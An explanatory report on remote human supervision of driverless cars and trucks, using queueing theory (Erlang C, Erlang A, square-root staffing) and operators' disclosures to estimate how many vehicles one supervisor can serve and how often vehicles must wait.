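# Remote human supervision of autonomous vehicles: how many vehicles one supervisor can serve, and how reliably

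## What do remote supervisors do, and what does the supervisor-to-vehicle ratio measure?

Remote supervisors are people outside a driverless car or truck who monitor it, drive it, or help it through situations that its software cannot resolve. They work at screens in operations centres, sometimes on another continent, and connect to the vehicles over a wireless network. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox run these centres, as do developers of driverless trucks such as Aurora. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) dates the first attempt to control a car remotely to 1925, when an operator in a following car controlled an automobile by radio. Software now does almost all of the driving, so a supervisor is needed only occasionally and can serve many vehicles.

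The number of vehicles one supervisor serves affects both cost and safety. Goodall points out that with one supervisor per vehicle, a company would save money over in-vehicle drivers only by hiring supervisors where wages are lower. When two vehicles share a supervisor, they will sometimes need help at the same moment, and one will have to wait. Companies and investors usually report the number as a ratio of supervisors to vehicles, but the meaning of that ratio depends on what a supervisor does during a single call for help.

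### One request from start to end

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses the example of a robotaxi approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The robotaxi detects the cones, but its software cannot determine which lane they close. It sends a request, which is one call for help from one vehicle, and Waymo's system passes the request to a free supervisor with the right certification. The supervisor sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the vehicle has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation developed. The supervisor then marks a lane as closed, tells the vehicle to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.

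The vehicle's software checks the answer against what its sensors show and can follow, delay or reject it. Other operators describe the same arrangement in letters that seven of them sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's supervisors can give information or advice, and the truck acts on it only when it can do so safely. In one case described in Waymo's letter, the vehicle waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it, and moved once the road had cleared. After each request, the supervisor returns to a common pool and takes the next one from any vehicle in the fleet.

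Operators differ in what the vehicle does while it waits for a supervisor's answer. Waymo's vehicles keep making their own driving decisions, and the company told Markey that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. In the example in Motional's letter to Markey, a vehicle that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point stops, then sends a request with a proposed plan, which the supervisor approves or replaces.

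### Assistance, driving and monitoring

The closed lane is an example of remote assistance, in which the supervisor gives information or advice and the vehicle's own system keeps driving. In remote driving, the supervisor steers, accelerates and brakes over the network. Both definitions follow SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by where human input enters the vehicle's driving software, which senses the surroundings, plans a movement and carries it out. Input at the sensing or planning stage is assistance, and input that goes straight to the controls is driving, whatever equipment the supervisor uses. For example, if a vehicle needs to know only whether a dark patch ahead is a shadow, a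 supervisor could answer by turning a steering wheel that doesn't move the car, and this would still be assistance.

In remote assistance, the vehicle usually contacts the supervisor, although a supervisor who spots trouble may also step in unasked. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes a scheme that allows both but favors contact started by the vehicle. Remote driving can also begin either way, or it can last for a whole trip. Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort. According to its letter to Markey, a supervisor can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. People at the scene also start some contacts. Tesla's riders can call for help, and Waymo has a special team that deals with police officers.

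In continuous monitoring, a person watches one or more vehicles for signs of trouble and initiates any contact. Shi and colleagues count it as part of the other two kinds of supervision, not a third kind, because nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and how to respond. It matters separately for staffing, though, because it takes up a person's time even when nothing happens. Waymo says that its supervisors do not do it. However, handling an individual request can also require monitoring. If a supervisor tells a vehicle to ignore an object it has detected and drive on, the vehicle goes somewhere its software would not have gone alone, where its collision avoidance may be unreliable. Shi and colleagues hold that the supervisor must keep watching until the vehicle is through, so a request that takes ten seconds to answer may occupy the supervisor for much longer.

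### The safe stop

If a vehicle cannot go on and no supervisor answers, it has to bring itself to a safe stop, which regulators and engineers call a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, and requires vehicles at its two highest levels of automation to reach it without human help. The definition doesn't specify where the vehicle must stop, so it may halt in its lane, pull off the road or drive back to its depot. Aurora wrote to Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

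Vehicles can share a supervisor if they can stop safely while waiting for an answer, because a late answer then only causes a delay. Without a safe stop, a late answer may cause a crash, so someone has to be ready at every moment. Safety researcher Philip Koopman drew the same conclusion in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. He said frequent requests may be a problem for the economics but not for safety. The danger he saw was a confused vehicle failing to send a request.

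Koopman's point holds less well for the people around the vehicle than for the vehicle itself. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused new problems. San Francisco's transport agency complained that robotaxis stopped in travel lanes and delayed buses and streetcars. During a 2024 storm in Austin, Texas, several vehicles pulled over in places that partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In March 2026, also in Austin, a robotaxi blocked an ambulance heading to a fatal shooting. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly another minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

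How long a vehicle can wait for a supervisor depends on where it has stopped. A three-minute wait on a quiet shoulder, for example, would bother nobody. Two fleets with the same number of requests may therefore need quite different numbers of supervisors.

### Three delays

Several things happen between the request and the answer, and discussions of remote supervision tend to run them together under the word "latency".

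Network latency is the time a signal takes to travel. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports median one-way latencies of about 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Latency hardly matters for remote assistance, because the vehicle keeps controlling itself, but it matters a great deal for remote driving, since a car at 30 km/h covers about four metres in half a second. Goodall reviewed experiments in which drivers coped well with steady delays below 170 milliseconds in one study and 300 in another, and did worse above thresholds of 300 to 700 milliseconds. Most of those tests took place in simulators or on closed tracks, and he doubts that the results apply to busy streets.

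A vehicle does not wait for a supervisor when one is idle, but may wait minutes when all are busy. The wait depends on staffing, and a faster network does not shorten it. It is the delay that queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes.

The time to grasp the scene begins when a supervisor opens the request. A supervisor who was not watching the vehicle has to work out where it is, what is blocking it and what the traffic is doing. None of the seven operators gave Markey a separate figure for this time. Waymo gave only the average total time from request to answer, "a matter of seconds". Markey also asked for the worst case, but no operator supplied it. The worst case matters because an average of a few seconds can include an occasional wait of several minutes.

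A vehicle is delayed both while it waits for a free supervisor and while the supervisor works out what is happening around it, but only the second delay takes up staff time.

### Offered load and the ceiling

Handling time is the total time one request occupies a supervisor. It includes understanding the scene, responding and any monitoring afterwards. In remote driving, it also includes returning control to the vehicle. Experts in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described this step as an exchange in which the vehicle reports that it can drive itself again, checks its confidence and then takes over.

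The request rate is the number of requests that reach supervisors in an hour. Goodall obtains it by multiplying the rate for one vehicle, *r*, by the number of vehicles in service, *n*. Multiplying again by the mean handling time, *h*, gives the offered load, *a*:

*a* = *r* × *n* × *h*

Workload is measured in erlangs, and one erlang is enough work to keep one person busy without pause. If 300 vehicles each send two requests an hour and each request takes 1.5 minutes to handle, the 600 requests create 900 minutes of work every hour, or 15 erlangs.

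A team of *N* supervisors can do at most *N* hours of work in an hour, so the offered load cannot stay above *N* for long without the backlog growing and growing. Put *r* × *n* × *h* ≤ *N* and rearrange:

*n* / *N* ≤ 1 / (*r* × *h*)

The left side is the number of vehicles per supervisor. The product *r* × *h* is the share of a vehicle's driving time during which it occupies a person, so the maximum is one divided by that share. If a vehicle needs one minute of attention per hour of driving, the maximum is 60, whether the minute comes as one request or as four of fifteen seconds each. If a person watches or drives the vehicle for the whole trip, the share is one, and a supervisor can serve only one vehicle.

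The table applies the formula to the three handling times that Goodall assumed and to three of his request rates.

| One request per vehicle every | Handling time 1 minute | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 hours | 600 | 120 | 60 |
| 397 hours | 23,820 | 4,764 | 2,382 |

Goodall derived the 397 hours in the bottom row from Waymo's 2018 reports on how often its test cars in California dropped out of automated mode. He had no data on requests for advice, which are different events, so the row is best read as an illustrative calculation. No fleet reaches its ceiling, because requests arrive at irregular intervals and vehicles would wait longer and longer for a team with no spare capacity.

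### Ways of counting a ratio

From here on, vehicles per supervisor means vehicles in service divided by supervisors on duty at the same moment. Published figures are often based on other counts. For example, a company might own 1,200 robotaxis, with 900 on the road and 20 supervisors on duty at the evening peak, and 300 vehicles and 10 supervisors at night. The supervisors work 12-hour shifts on the pattern that Interiano describes for Aurora, four days on and three off, then three on and four off, so each person works every second day on average. Covering 30 shifts a day therefore takes 60 people, not counting cover for illness and holidays.

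| What the company counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on the road and supervisors on duty, evening peak | 900 ÷ 20 | 45 |
| Vehicles on the road and supervisors on duty, night | 300 ÷ 10 | 30 |
| Vehicles owned and supervisors on duty at the peak | 1,200 ÷ 20 | 60 |
| Vehicles on the road at the peak and all staff | 900 ÷ 60 | 15 |
| Vehicles owned and all staff | 1,200 ÷ 60 | 20 |

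The same operation can report anything from 15 to 60 vehicles per supervisor, depending on which vehicles and supervisors it counts. Goodall's staffing estimates use the kind of count that gives the low figure. He adds the day and night shifts, doubles the sum to allow for days off, and compares the result with peak traffic. The best-known figure for Waymo, 43, uses the kind that gives the high figure. According to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a newsletter calculated it by dividing the whole fleet, including cars that were charging or parked, by the supervisors on duty. Averages over several cities also hide differences. The Chinese operator WeRide reported 40 vehicles per supervisor overall but had about three in Saudi Arabia.

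The definition of a supervisor is also unsettled. The January 2026 draft of California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) groups remote assistance, remote driving, customer support and dispatching as "remote operations support". A company that counted everyone in that group would report far fewer vehicles per supervisor than one that counted only the people who answer vehicles. Breaks have a smaller effect. According to May Mobility's letter to Markey, its supervisors work 6 hours 55 minutes of the 8 hours 15 minutes between arrival and departure, so on average about a sixth of the people on shift are away from their desks.

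Even a carefully counted ratio depends on both how much help the vehicles need and how much of the supervisors' time the company leaves idle. In the example of 45 vehicles per supervisor, if each vehicle needs a minute of help per hour, the supervisors are busy 75% of the time. If each needs six seconds per hour, they are busy 7.5% of the time. In the first case, the company is already close to its ceiling of 60 vehicles per supervisor and could add few without hiring. In the second, the ceiling is 600. An outsider would need the request rate and the handling time to tell the two cases apart, and none of the seven operators gave Markey either figure.

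## How many vehicles can one supervisor serve if vehicles can wait for help?

Because requests arrive irregularly, a company that wants short waits has to pay supervisors to be idle for part of their shift. The share of idle time depends on the size of the team.

If each vehicle sends one request per hour of driving, and each request occupies a supervisor for one minute on average, one supervisor can serve at most 60 vehicles. At that limit, supervisors would never be idle.

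### The chance of waiting

Call centre planners solved the same problem long before driverless cars existed. *Telephone Call Centers* (2003), by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, reviews their methods. The usual starting point is a simplified waiting model. In this model, requests arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). Handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones. Any free supervisor takes the request that has waited longest, and no vehicle withdraws its request.

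Most of this fits remote supervision reasonably well. A large fleet produces a stream of requests from many vehicles that each call rarely, and such streams are close to Poisson. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, each remote operator also handles one vehicle at a time, while a separate fleet manager watches the rest. Independence is the weak point, because a single power cut can stop many vehicles at once. Some designs also break independence on purpose. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) analyses a system in which a vehicle in difficulty sends its situation ahead, software simulates several ways it could develop, and a different person responds to each, so one request creates several tasks at once.

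We can find the chance that a request must wait by tracking the number of requests present, including those that supervisors are already handling. This number rises by one when a request arrives, which happens λ = *r* × *n* times an hour, and falls by one when a supervisor finishes a request. One supervisor finishes μ = 1/*h* requests an hour, so *k* busy supervisors finish *k* × μ, where *k* is at most *N*, the number of supervisors.

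Over a long period, the count must go from *k* to *k* + 1 as often as it comes back. The time with *k* + 1 requests present is therefore *a*/(*k* + 1) times the time with *k* present, where *a* is the offered load. Once all *N* supervisors are busy, the factor stays at *a*/*N*. If the time with no requests counts as 1, the times with one, two and more requests present are:

*a*, *a*²/2!, *a*³/3!, … up to *a*ᴺ/*N*!, then shrinking by *a*/*N* at each step

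The terms from *N* onwards cover the moments when every supervisor is busy. They add up to *T* = (*a*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *a*). A request that arrives at a random moment has to wait if it falls in one of those periods, so the chance of waiting is:

*C* = *T* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *T*)

This is the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2020) applied to remote supervisors.

Suppose one supervisor looks after 12 vehicles. The load is 0.2 erlangs, *T* is 0.25, and *C* is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. If five supervisors share 60 vehicles, the load is 1 erlang, *T* is 0.0104, the terms before it add up to 2.7083, and *C* is 0.38%. Both arrangements have 12 vehicles per supervisor, and in both the supervisors are idle 80% of the time. *C* is lower for the team because a vehicle waits only if all five supervisors are busy at once.

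The length of the wait depends on spare capacity, the number of requests per hour that the full team could finish beyond those that arrive. The chance of waiting longer than a time *t* is:

*P*(wait > *t*) = *C* × exp(−(*N*μ − λ)*t*)

The lone supervisor can finish 60 requests an hour and receives 12, leaving spare capacity for 48. Vehicles that have to wait are delayed by 1/48 of an hour on average, or 75 seconds, and 9% of all requests wait longer than a minute. The team of five has spare capacity for 240 requests an hour. The few vehicles that have to wait for the team are delayed by 15 seconds on average, and only 7 in 100,000 of all requests wait longer than a minute.

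The same formulas apply to the company with 900 robotaxis on the road and 20 supervisors at the evening peak. If each vehicle needs one minute of help per hour, the load is 15 erlangs and 16% of requests have to wait. Those requests wait 12 seconds on average, and about one in a thousand of all requests waits more than a minute. A ratio of 45 vehicles per supervisor would be comfortable for vehicles stopped on a quiet shoulder. A 12-second wait might still be acceptable for a vehicle blocking a tram line, but the company would have to know how often the longer waits fall on such vehicles.

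Gans and colleagues plotted average waits against staff occupancy for 3,867 hours of operation at a small call centre in 1999. The data follow the shape of the curve that the theory predicts, though individual hours scatter widely around it.

### A stopped vehicle sends no requests

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive at the same average rate however many vehicles are already waiting. This is slightly wrong for a small fleet. If two of 12 vehicles are stopped, only the ten still driving can make new requests.

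The machine-repair model covers the case where vehicles can wait for help. It describes a factory with a fixed number of machines that break down from time to time and a repairer who fixes them one by one. *Marginal queue length approximations for a two-layered network with correlated queues* (2014) calls it one of the key models for problems with a finite input population. Here, the vehicles are the machines and the supervisor is the repairer. The calculation is the same as before, except that the request rate falls as vehicles stop.

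With one supervisor and 12 vehicles, a vehicle that needs help can have at most 11 others ahead of it. The times with 0, 1, 2, … of those 11 stopped are in the proportions 1, 11/60, (11 × 10)/60², …, which add up to 1.219. The supervisor is free for 1/1.219 of the time, or 82%, so 18% of requests wait instead of 20%. For five supervisors and 60 vehicles, the share that waits falls from 0.38% to 0.30%. The correction always lowers the share that waits, but at these staffing levels it is too small to change a decision.

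The choice of model matters more when a team is badly short of people. Erlang C gives no finite wait for one supervisor with 60 vehicles, because the load equals the capacity and the queue would grow forever. In the machine-repair model the queue is limited, because stopped vehicles make no new requests. The supervisor is busy 90% of the time and handles 54 requests an hour. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives the rule that the number of machines running equals the rate of repairs multiplied by the mean time between breakdowns. By that rule, 54 vehicles are driving and about six are stopped at any moment. A vehicle waits more than five minutes on average for the supervisor. The company could truthfully report 60 vehicles per supervisor while a tenth of its fleet is stopped.

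### Pooling

The comparison between one supervisor with 12 vehicles and five sharing 60 shows the benefit of pooling, or having one team serve all vehicles. When each supervisor has a fixed group, one can be idle while vehicles wait for another, which cannot happen with a shared queue.

Pooling even two supervisors lets each serve many more vehicles. If a company accepts that 20% of requests wait, a lone supervisor can serve 12 vehicles, while two supervisors who share their vehicles can serve 22 each. Powel and Morgansen (2012), in *Multiserver queueing for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles*, studied the same effect for unmanned aircraft and predicted increases of up to 50% in vehicles per operator. The gain depends on how many people join the pool and how much waiting the company allows.

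Random arrivals from several places can be combined into one stream. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses this property for a central team that supervises automated cars as they join a motorway, treating arrivals at all the on-ramps as one queue. A company can pool requests from several cities in the same way. With 1,500 vehicles in each of four cities, the load is 25 erlangs per city. To keep the share of waiting requests at or below 1%, the company needs 39 supervisors per city, or 156 in total, but a single centre for all four cities needs only 125. If that centre had all 156 supervisors, fewer than one request in a million would have to wait.

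The next table gives the smallest team that keeps waiting at or below 1% as the fleet grows. The figures come from the Erlang C formula.

| Offered load | Vehicles in service | Supervisors needed | Vehicles per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 erlang | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 erlangs | 600 | 19 | 32 |
| 100 erlangs | 6,000 | 125 | 48 |
| 1,000 erlangs | 60,000 | 1,077 | 56 |

The vehicles that do wait also wait less in a large fleet. Their average delay is *h*/(*N* − *a*), which falls from 15 seconds in the top row to less than one second in the bottom row.

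Real teams are less fully pooled than those in the table. Waymo routes requests to supervisors with the right certification, and a company that operates in several countries may need people who know the local language and road rules. Each of these restrictions splits the team into smaller ones. Gans and colleagues describe a large call centre whose agents were busy only about 80% of the time at the daily peak. They attribute this to a routing scheme that kept specialists from taking ordinary calls.

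### Square-root staffing

The table follows a simple rule. Imagine a company with so many supervisors that no request ever waits. The number of busy supervisors at any moment then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *a* and standard deviation √*a*. At a load of 100 erlangs, the number busy usually lies within about 10 of 100. At 10,000 erlangs, it usually lies within about 100 of 10,000. Random fluctuations grow with the fleet, but much more slowly than the fleet does. A real team therefore needs enough people for the average load plus a reserve in proportion to the fluctuations:

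*N* = *a* + β√*a*

The number β measures how generous the reserve is. Telephone engineers used this square-root rule long before anyone proved it. According to Gans and colleagues, Erlang described it in 1924 and reported that the Copenhagen Telephone Company had relied on it since 1913. The formal proof came from Halfin and Whitt (1981), in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*. They showed that if a company keeps β fixed while its load grows, the share of requests that wait settles at a value between zero and one:

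*C* → 1 / (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β))

Here φ(β) is the height of the standard normal curve at β, and Φ(β) is the area under the curve to the left of it. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give a short derivation. Write ρ for *a*/*N*, the share of time that supervisors are busy, and *B* for the chance that all supervisors are busy in the loss model, where requests that find no one free disappear. The Erlang C formula then becomes:

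*C* = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*B*)

As the team grows under the square-root rule, ρ approaches 1 and (1 − ρ)√*N* approaches β. *B*√*N* approaches φ(β)/Φ(β), because a Poisson distribution with a large mean is approximately normal. The ratio (1 − ρ)/*B* therefore approaches βΦ(β)/φ(β), which completes the formula.

For 1% waiting, β is about 2.37, and the rule gives 4, 18, 124 and 1,076 supervisors for the four loads in the table. Each number is one fewer than the exact answer. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues also found that the rule was off by at most one.

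The rule also explains why the gain from pooling fades. Dividing the number of vehicles by *N* gives:

vehicles per supervisor = ceiling / (1 + β/√*a*)

The term β/√*a* is the reserve as a share of the load, and it falls by a factor of ten only when the load grows a hundredfold. The reserve is larger than the load at 1 erlang, about a quarter of the load at 100 erlangs, and about 2% at 10,000. In the table, growth from 60 vehicles to 600 adds 20 vehicles per supervisor, growth from 600 to 6,000 adds 16, and growth from 6,000 to 60,000 adds eight. Further growth could add no more than four, since the ceiling is 60 vehicles per supervisor.

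A company with several thousand vehicles therefore already has most of the benefit of size. It can raise its ratio much further only by raising the ceiling, which requires fewer or shorter requests. If the company in the third row halved its handling time to 30 seconds, its load would fall to 50 erlangs and its ceiling would rise to 120. Each supervisor could then serve about 90 vehicles with the same share waiting, whereas tenfold growth would raise the number only from 48 to 56.

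The reserve has to be larger if requests come in clusters. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues generalize the rule by setting the reserve at β times the standard deviation of demand, whatever its distribution. Suppose rain and roadworks double that standard deviation from its Poisson value. At 100 erlangs, the reserve then doubles from 24 people to 48, and vehicles per supervisor fall from 48 to about 40.

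### What a stricter target costs

The 1% target is only a convention, so the next table shows how many supervisors the running example needs for looser and tighter targets. In the last column, the target is instead that at most 1% of requests wait longer than 30 seconds.

| Offered load | 10% wait | 1% wait | 0.1% wait | One in a million waits | 1% wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
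| 1 erlang | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 erlangs | 16 | 19 | 22 | 29 | 15 |
| 100 erlangs | 115 | 125 | 134 | 152 | 108 |
| 1,000 erlangs | 1,046 | 1,077 | 1,101 | 1,155 | 1,009 |

A stricter target requires a larger proportional increase in supervisors for a small fleet than for a large one. Cutting the share of requests that have to wait from one in a hundred to one in a million doubles the team for 60 vehicles, from five to ten, but adds only 7% (78 people) for 60,000 vehicles. Goodall found a similarly small increase in a calculation for a whole country, where tightening the target failure rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ took only 6.3% more supervisors. The increase is small for large fleets because the tail of the distribution falls off very quickly, so each extra supervisor cuts the chance of waiting by a larger factor than the one before. However, these tiny probabilities depend heavily on the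 assumption that requests are independent, so they are much less reliable than the figures in the 1% column.

If vehicles can wait half a minute for help, a fleet of 600 needs 15 supervisors instead of 19, which raises vehicles per supervisor from 32 to 40. With 60,000 vehicles, each supervisor can serve 59, almost the ceiling. In a large team, some supervisor finishes a request every fraction of a second, so a vehicle that has to wait soon reaches the front of the queue.

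Another way to choose a target is to put a price on waiting. Gans and colleagues give the β that minimizes total cost for any ratio between the cost of an hour of waiting and the cost of an hour of staff time. If waiting costs ten times as much, the best β is 1.68. In their example, a load of 400 erlangs then calls for a reserve of about 34 people, and agents are busy 92% of the time. In the running example, the same load corresponds to 24,000 vehicles, or 55 per supervisor. If waiting costs a hundred times as much as staff time, β rises only to about 2.3 and vehicles per supervisor fall to 54. A company can therefore be quite wrong about the cost of a stopped vehicle without choosing a very different team size. The calculation assumes that costs rise steadily with time, which is plausible for annoyed passengers and delayed buses but not for a stopped vehicle that keeps an ambulance from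 a patient.

Call centres have made very different choices about how busy to keep agents and how long callers wait. In one busy hour at a catalogue retailer, about 95 agents handled 765 calls. They were busy about 65% of the time, and callers waited about one second on average. At a health insurer's 12 centres, agents were busy 91% of the time and callers waited 31 seconds on average. The number of vehicles per supervisor is the ceiling multiplied by the share of time supervisors are busy. With a ceiling of 60, a supervisor would therefore serve about 39 vehicles if kept as busy as the retailer's agents and about 55 if kept as busy as the insurer's.

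### Uneven handling times

Some requests take ten seconds and others take many minutes, especially if a supervisor has to watch the vehicle through a difficult stretch. Gans and colleagues approximate the effect of this variation on the average wait by multiplying the Erlang C result by (1 + *s*²)/2, where *s* is the standard deviation of the handling time divided by its mean. For the exponential distribution, *s* is 1, so the factor is 1.

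Suppose 90% of requests take 20 seconds and 10% take seven minutes. The mean is still one minute, but the standard deviation is two minutes, so *s* is 2 and the factor is 2.5. With one supervisor and 12 vehicles, 20% of requests would still have to wait. The average wait among those requests would rise from 75 seconds to more than three minutes, because a request that arrives during a long one has to wait for it to finish. If every request took exactly one minute, *s* would be zero and the average wait would be half of the original 75 seconds.

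A company that knows only its mean handling time could therefore badly misjudge its waits, even if it correctly estimates how many supervisors are busy on average. The approximation works best for small teams. In large teams, a few long requests tie up only a small share of the supervisors, and Gans and colleagues warn that the approximation can be inaccurate. One remedy is to send long cases to a separate group, but that gives up part of the benefit of pooling.

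### Requests that resolve themselves

Waymo says its vehicles resolve most requests before anyone answers. A parked van may drive off, for example, or the software may find a way around it. Something similar happens in call centres when callers hang up before they are answered, which is called abandonment. The Swedish engineer Conny Palm added abandonment to the waiting model by giving every caller a random amount of patience, and planners call the result Erlang A. When the model is applied to vehicles, patience is the time until the problem goes away without the supervisor's help.

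Abandonment shortens waits far more than an even cut of the same size in requests. *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers* (Mandelbaum and Zeltyn, 2005) works through a case that matches the running example. Requests arrive at 48 a minute, as they would from 2,880 vehicles, and take one minute each. Fifty people answer them, which is equivalent to 57.6 vehicles per supervisor. If nobody gives up, the average wait is 20.8 seconds. If callers have an average patience of two minutes, 3.1% give up and the average wait drops to 3.7 seconds. Cutting the flow of calls evenly by 3.1% would reduce the wait only to 8.8 seconds. Callers give up when the queue is long, so abandonment removes work when the team is busiest.

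Accounting for callers who give up also removes the hard ceiling on vehicles per supervisor. In another of their examples, the load is 100 erlangs and the average patience equals the average handling time. With 100 people on duty, which would be 60 vehicles per supervisor, about half of the calls get an immediate answer, the average wait is 2.3 seconds, and 4% of callers give up. With 90 people, or 67 vehicles per supervisor, the system still works, but only 15% get an immediate answer and 11% give up. Under Erlang C, the queue would grow without limit in both cases. The ceiling still limits the requests that supervisors answer, so supervisors can exceed it only because some requests never reach a person.

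At low loads, abandonment has little effect. If a stuck vehicle's problem goes away after one minute on average, 18% of requests wait instead of 20% for the lone supervisor with 12 vehicles, and 0.37% wait instead of 0.38% for the team of five with 60 vehicles. A company that staffs for very short waits gains almost nothing from abandonment, since hardly any request waits long enough for the problem to go away.

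How much a real company gains depends on when its requests resolve themselves. Suppose each vehicle sends ten requests an hour and nine of them resolve themselves. If all nine do so before a supervisor opens them, they take no staff time and the ceiling stays at 60 vehicles. If a supervisor spends six seconds on each of the nine before it resolves itself, they take 54 seconds. With the one real request, each vehicle then needs 114 seconds of attention an hour, and the ceiling drops to 32. Answering faster can therefore add work, because supervisors open more requests that would have resolved themselves.

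Unlike a caller who hangs up, a blocked vehicle cannot lose patience and leave the queue. It leaves when the obstacle goes or somebody moves the vehicle. Tandon and colleagues note that many of the failures they collected drew in first responders, who had to contact remote assistance or switch off the automation by hand. The company's figures look the same whether the queue shrinks because police are clearing cars or because vehicles are driving off. A company that uses Erlang A to justify a smaller team should not count vehicles cleared by first responders as resolved requests. It should also count how many vehicles send another request a minute after one is resolved, because the work was only postponed.

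### Demand that changes through the day

The formulas so far assume a steady load, but a robotaxi fleet is busier at rush hour than at night, so planners split the day into short periods, usually half an hour, and apply the formula to each. If the company with 900 vehicles on the road in the evening and 300 at night keeps the 1% target, it needs 26 supervisors for the evening load of 15 erlangs and 12 for the night load of 5. That is 35 vehicles per supervisor in the evening and 25 at night, with the same vehicles and the same quality of service. The ratio falls at night because a smaller fleet needs a proportionally larger reserve, so the drop need not mean that the software is getting worse or that the company is wasteful.

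A team sized for the average load is too small at the peak. Suppose the fleet spends half its time at 15 erlangs, in the evening, and half at 5, at night. The average load of 10 erlangs requires 19 supervisors to keep the share of requests that wait to 1%. With 19 on duty throughout, 24% of evening requests would wait. Almost no night requests would wait, but the night team would have seven more people than the 12 it needs. Since three quarters of the requests come in the evening, about 18% of all requests would wait instead of the planned 1%.

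The half-hour method works for one-minute requests because they are short compared with half an hour, so the team adjusts to a new request rate almost at once. It works less well for long requests, because the number of busy supervisors lags the request rate by roughly one handling time. If remote drives take 20 minutes, the team is busiest about 20 minutes after requests peak. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues describe a method that allows for this lag by estimating how many recent requests are still in progress and applying the square-root rule to that load. In their simulation, the chance of delay stayed close to the target through a day of strongly varying demand, but drifted under the simpler method.

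A team that is too small, even briefly, builds up a backlog that no steady-state formula describes. If the evening rush begins while only the night team of 12 is on duty, 15 requests arrive each minute and the supervisors finish 12. After ten minutes, 30 vehicles are waiting, and the last in line will wait another two and a half minutes for an answer.

Shifts make it harder to match staffing to demand. Goodall assumed 12-hour shifts, each with enough people for its busiest hour. In the American traffic data he used, the busiest hour had 1.2 times the average traffic of the day shift but 2.3 times that of the night shift, because the roads empty after midnight. If robotaxi demand had the same pattern and the company kept 26 people on by day and 12 at night, it would average 29 vehicles per supervisor by day and 11 at night. The 24-hour average would be about 23, although the evening peak reaches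 35 and the ceiling is 60. Shorter or staggered shifts would close part of this gap, because the company could send people home as the streets empty.

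## How many supervisors are needed when help must come at once?

A vehicle that has stopped safely can wait for a supervisor, but a car about to join fast traffic from a ramp will reach the highway within seconds, whether or not a supervisor is free. The important measure for such cars is coverage, the share of requests that get a supervisor in time.

MIT engineer Cathy Wu and two graduate students, Cameron Hickert and Sirui Li, analysed this case in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*. In their scheme, autonomous vehicles drive themselves along the highway, and a remote supervisor takes control for merges that could end in a collision. MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles* described the scheme as hypothetical at highway speeds, which are far above Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving. The mathematics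 still applies to any request that is worthless if answered late.

### When a merge needs a supervisor

Supervising every merge would waste effort, since many cars join an empty stretch of road. Hickert, Li and Wu leave out the merges in which no collision is possible. They work out how far each vehicle could travel within a few seconds if it accelerated as hard as it could:

*D* = *v* × *t* + ½ × *c* × *t*²

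Here *v* is the vehicle's speed, *c* is the vehicle's greatest acceleration and *t* is the number of seconds the system looks ahead. The system calls a supervisor if the merging car and at least one vehicle on the highway could both reach the merge point within *t* seconds. The supervisor then stays with the car until the merge is over.

Suppose the system looks five seconds ahead and any car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. In that time, a merging car at 20 metres per second could cover 138 metres, and a highway car at 30 metres per second could cover 188. If the merging car is 100 metres from the merge point and the nearest highway car is 250 metres away, no supervisor is needed. If the highway car is 180 metres away, the system calls one, because the cars could meet if the highway driver sped up, although at steady speeds the merging car would arrive a second earlier.

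The rule is cautious because drivers seldom accelerate that hard, but the choice of *t* matters more. Hickert, Li and Wu took five to eight seconds from an experiment on how long people need to take control of a vehicle safely. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) chose five seconds in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*. They cite a review of 129 studies in which more than 80% of the average takeover times were below five seconds. They also note that Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, answered 98% of its remote assistance sessions within three seconds.

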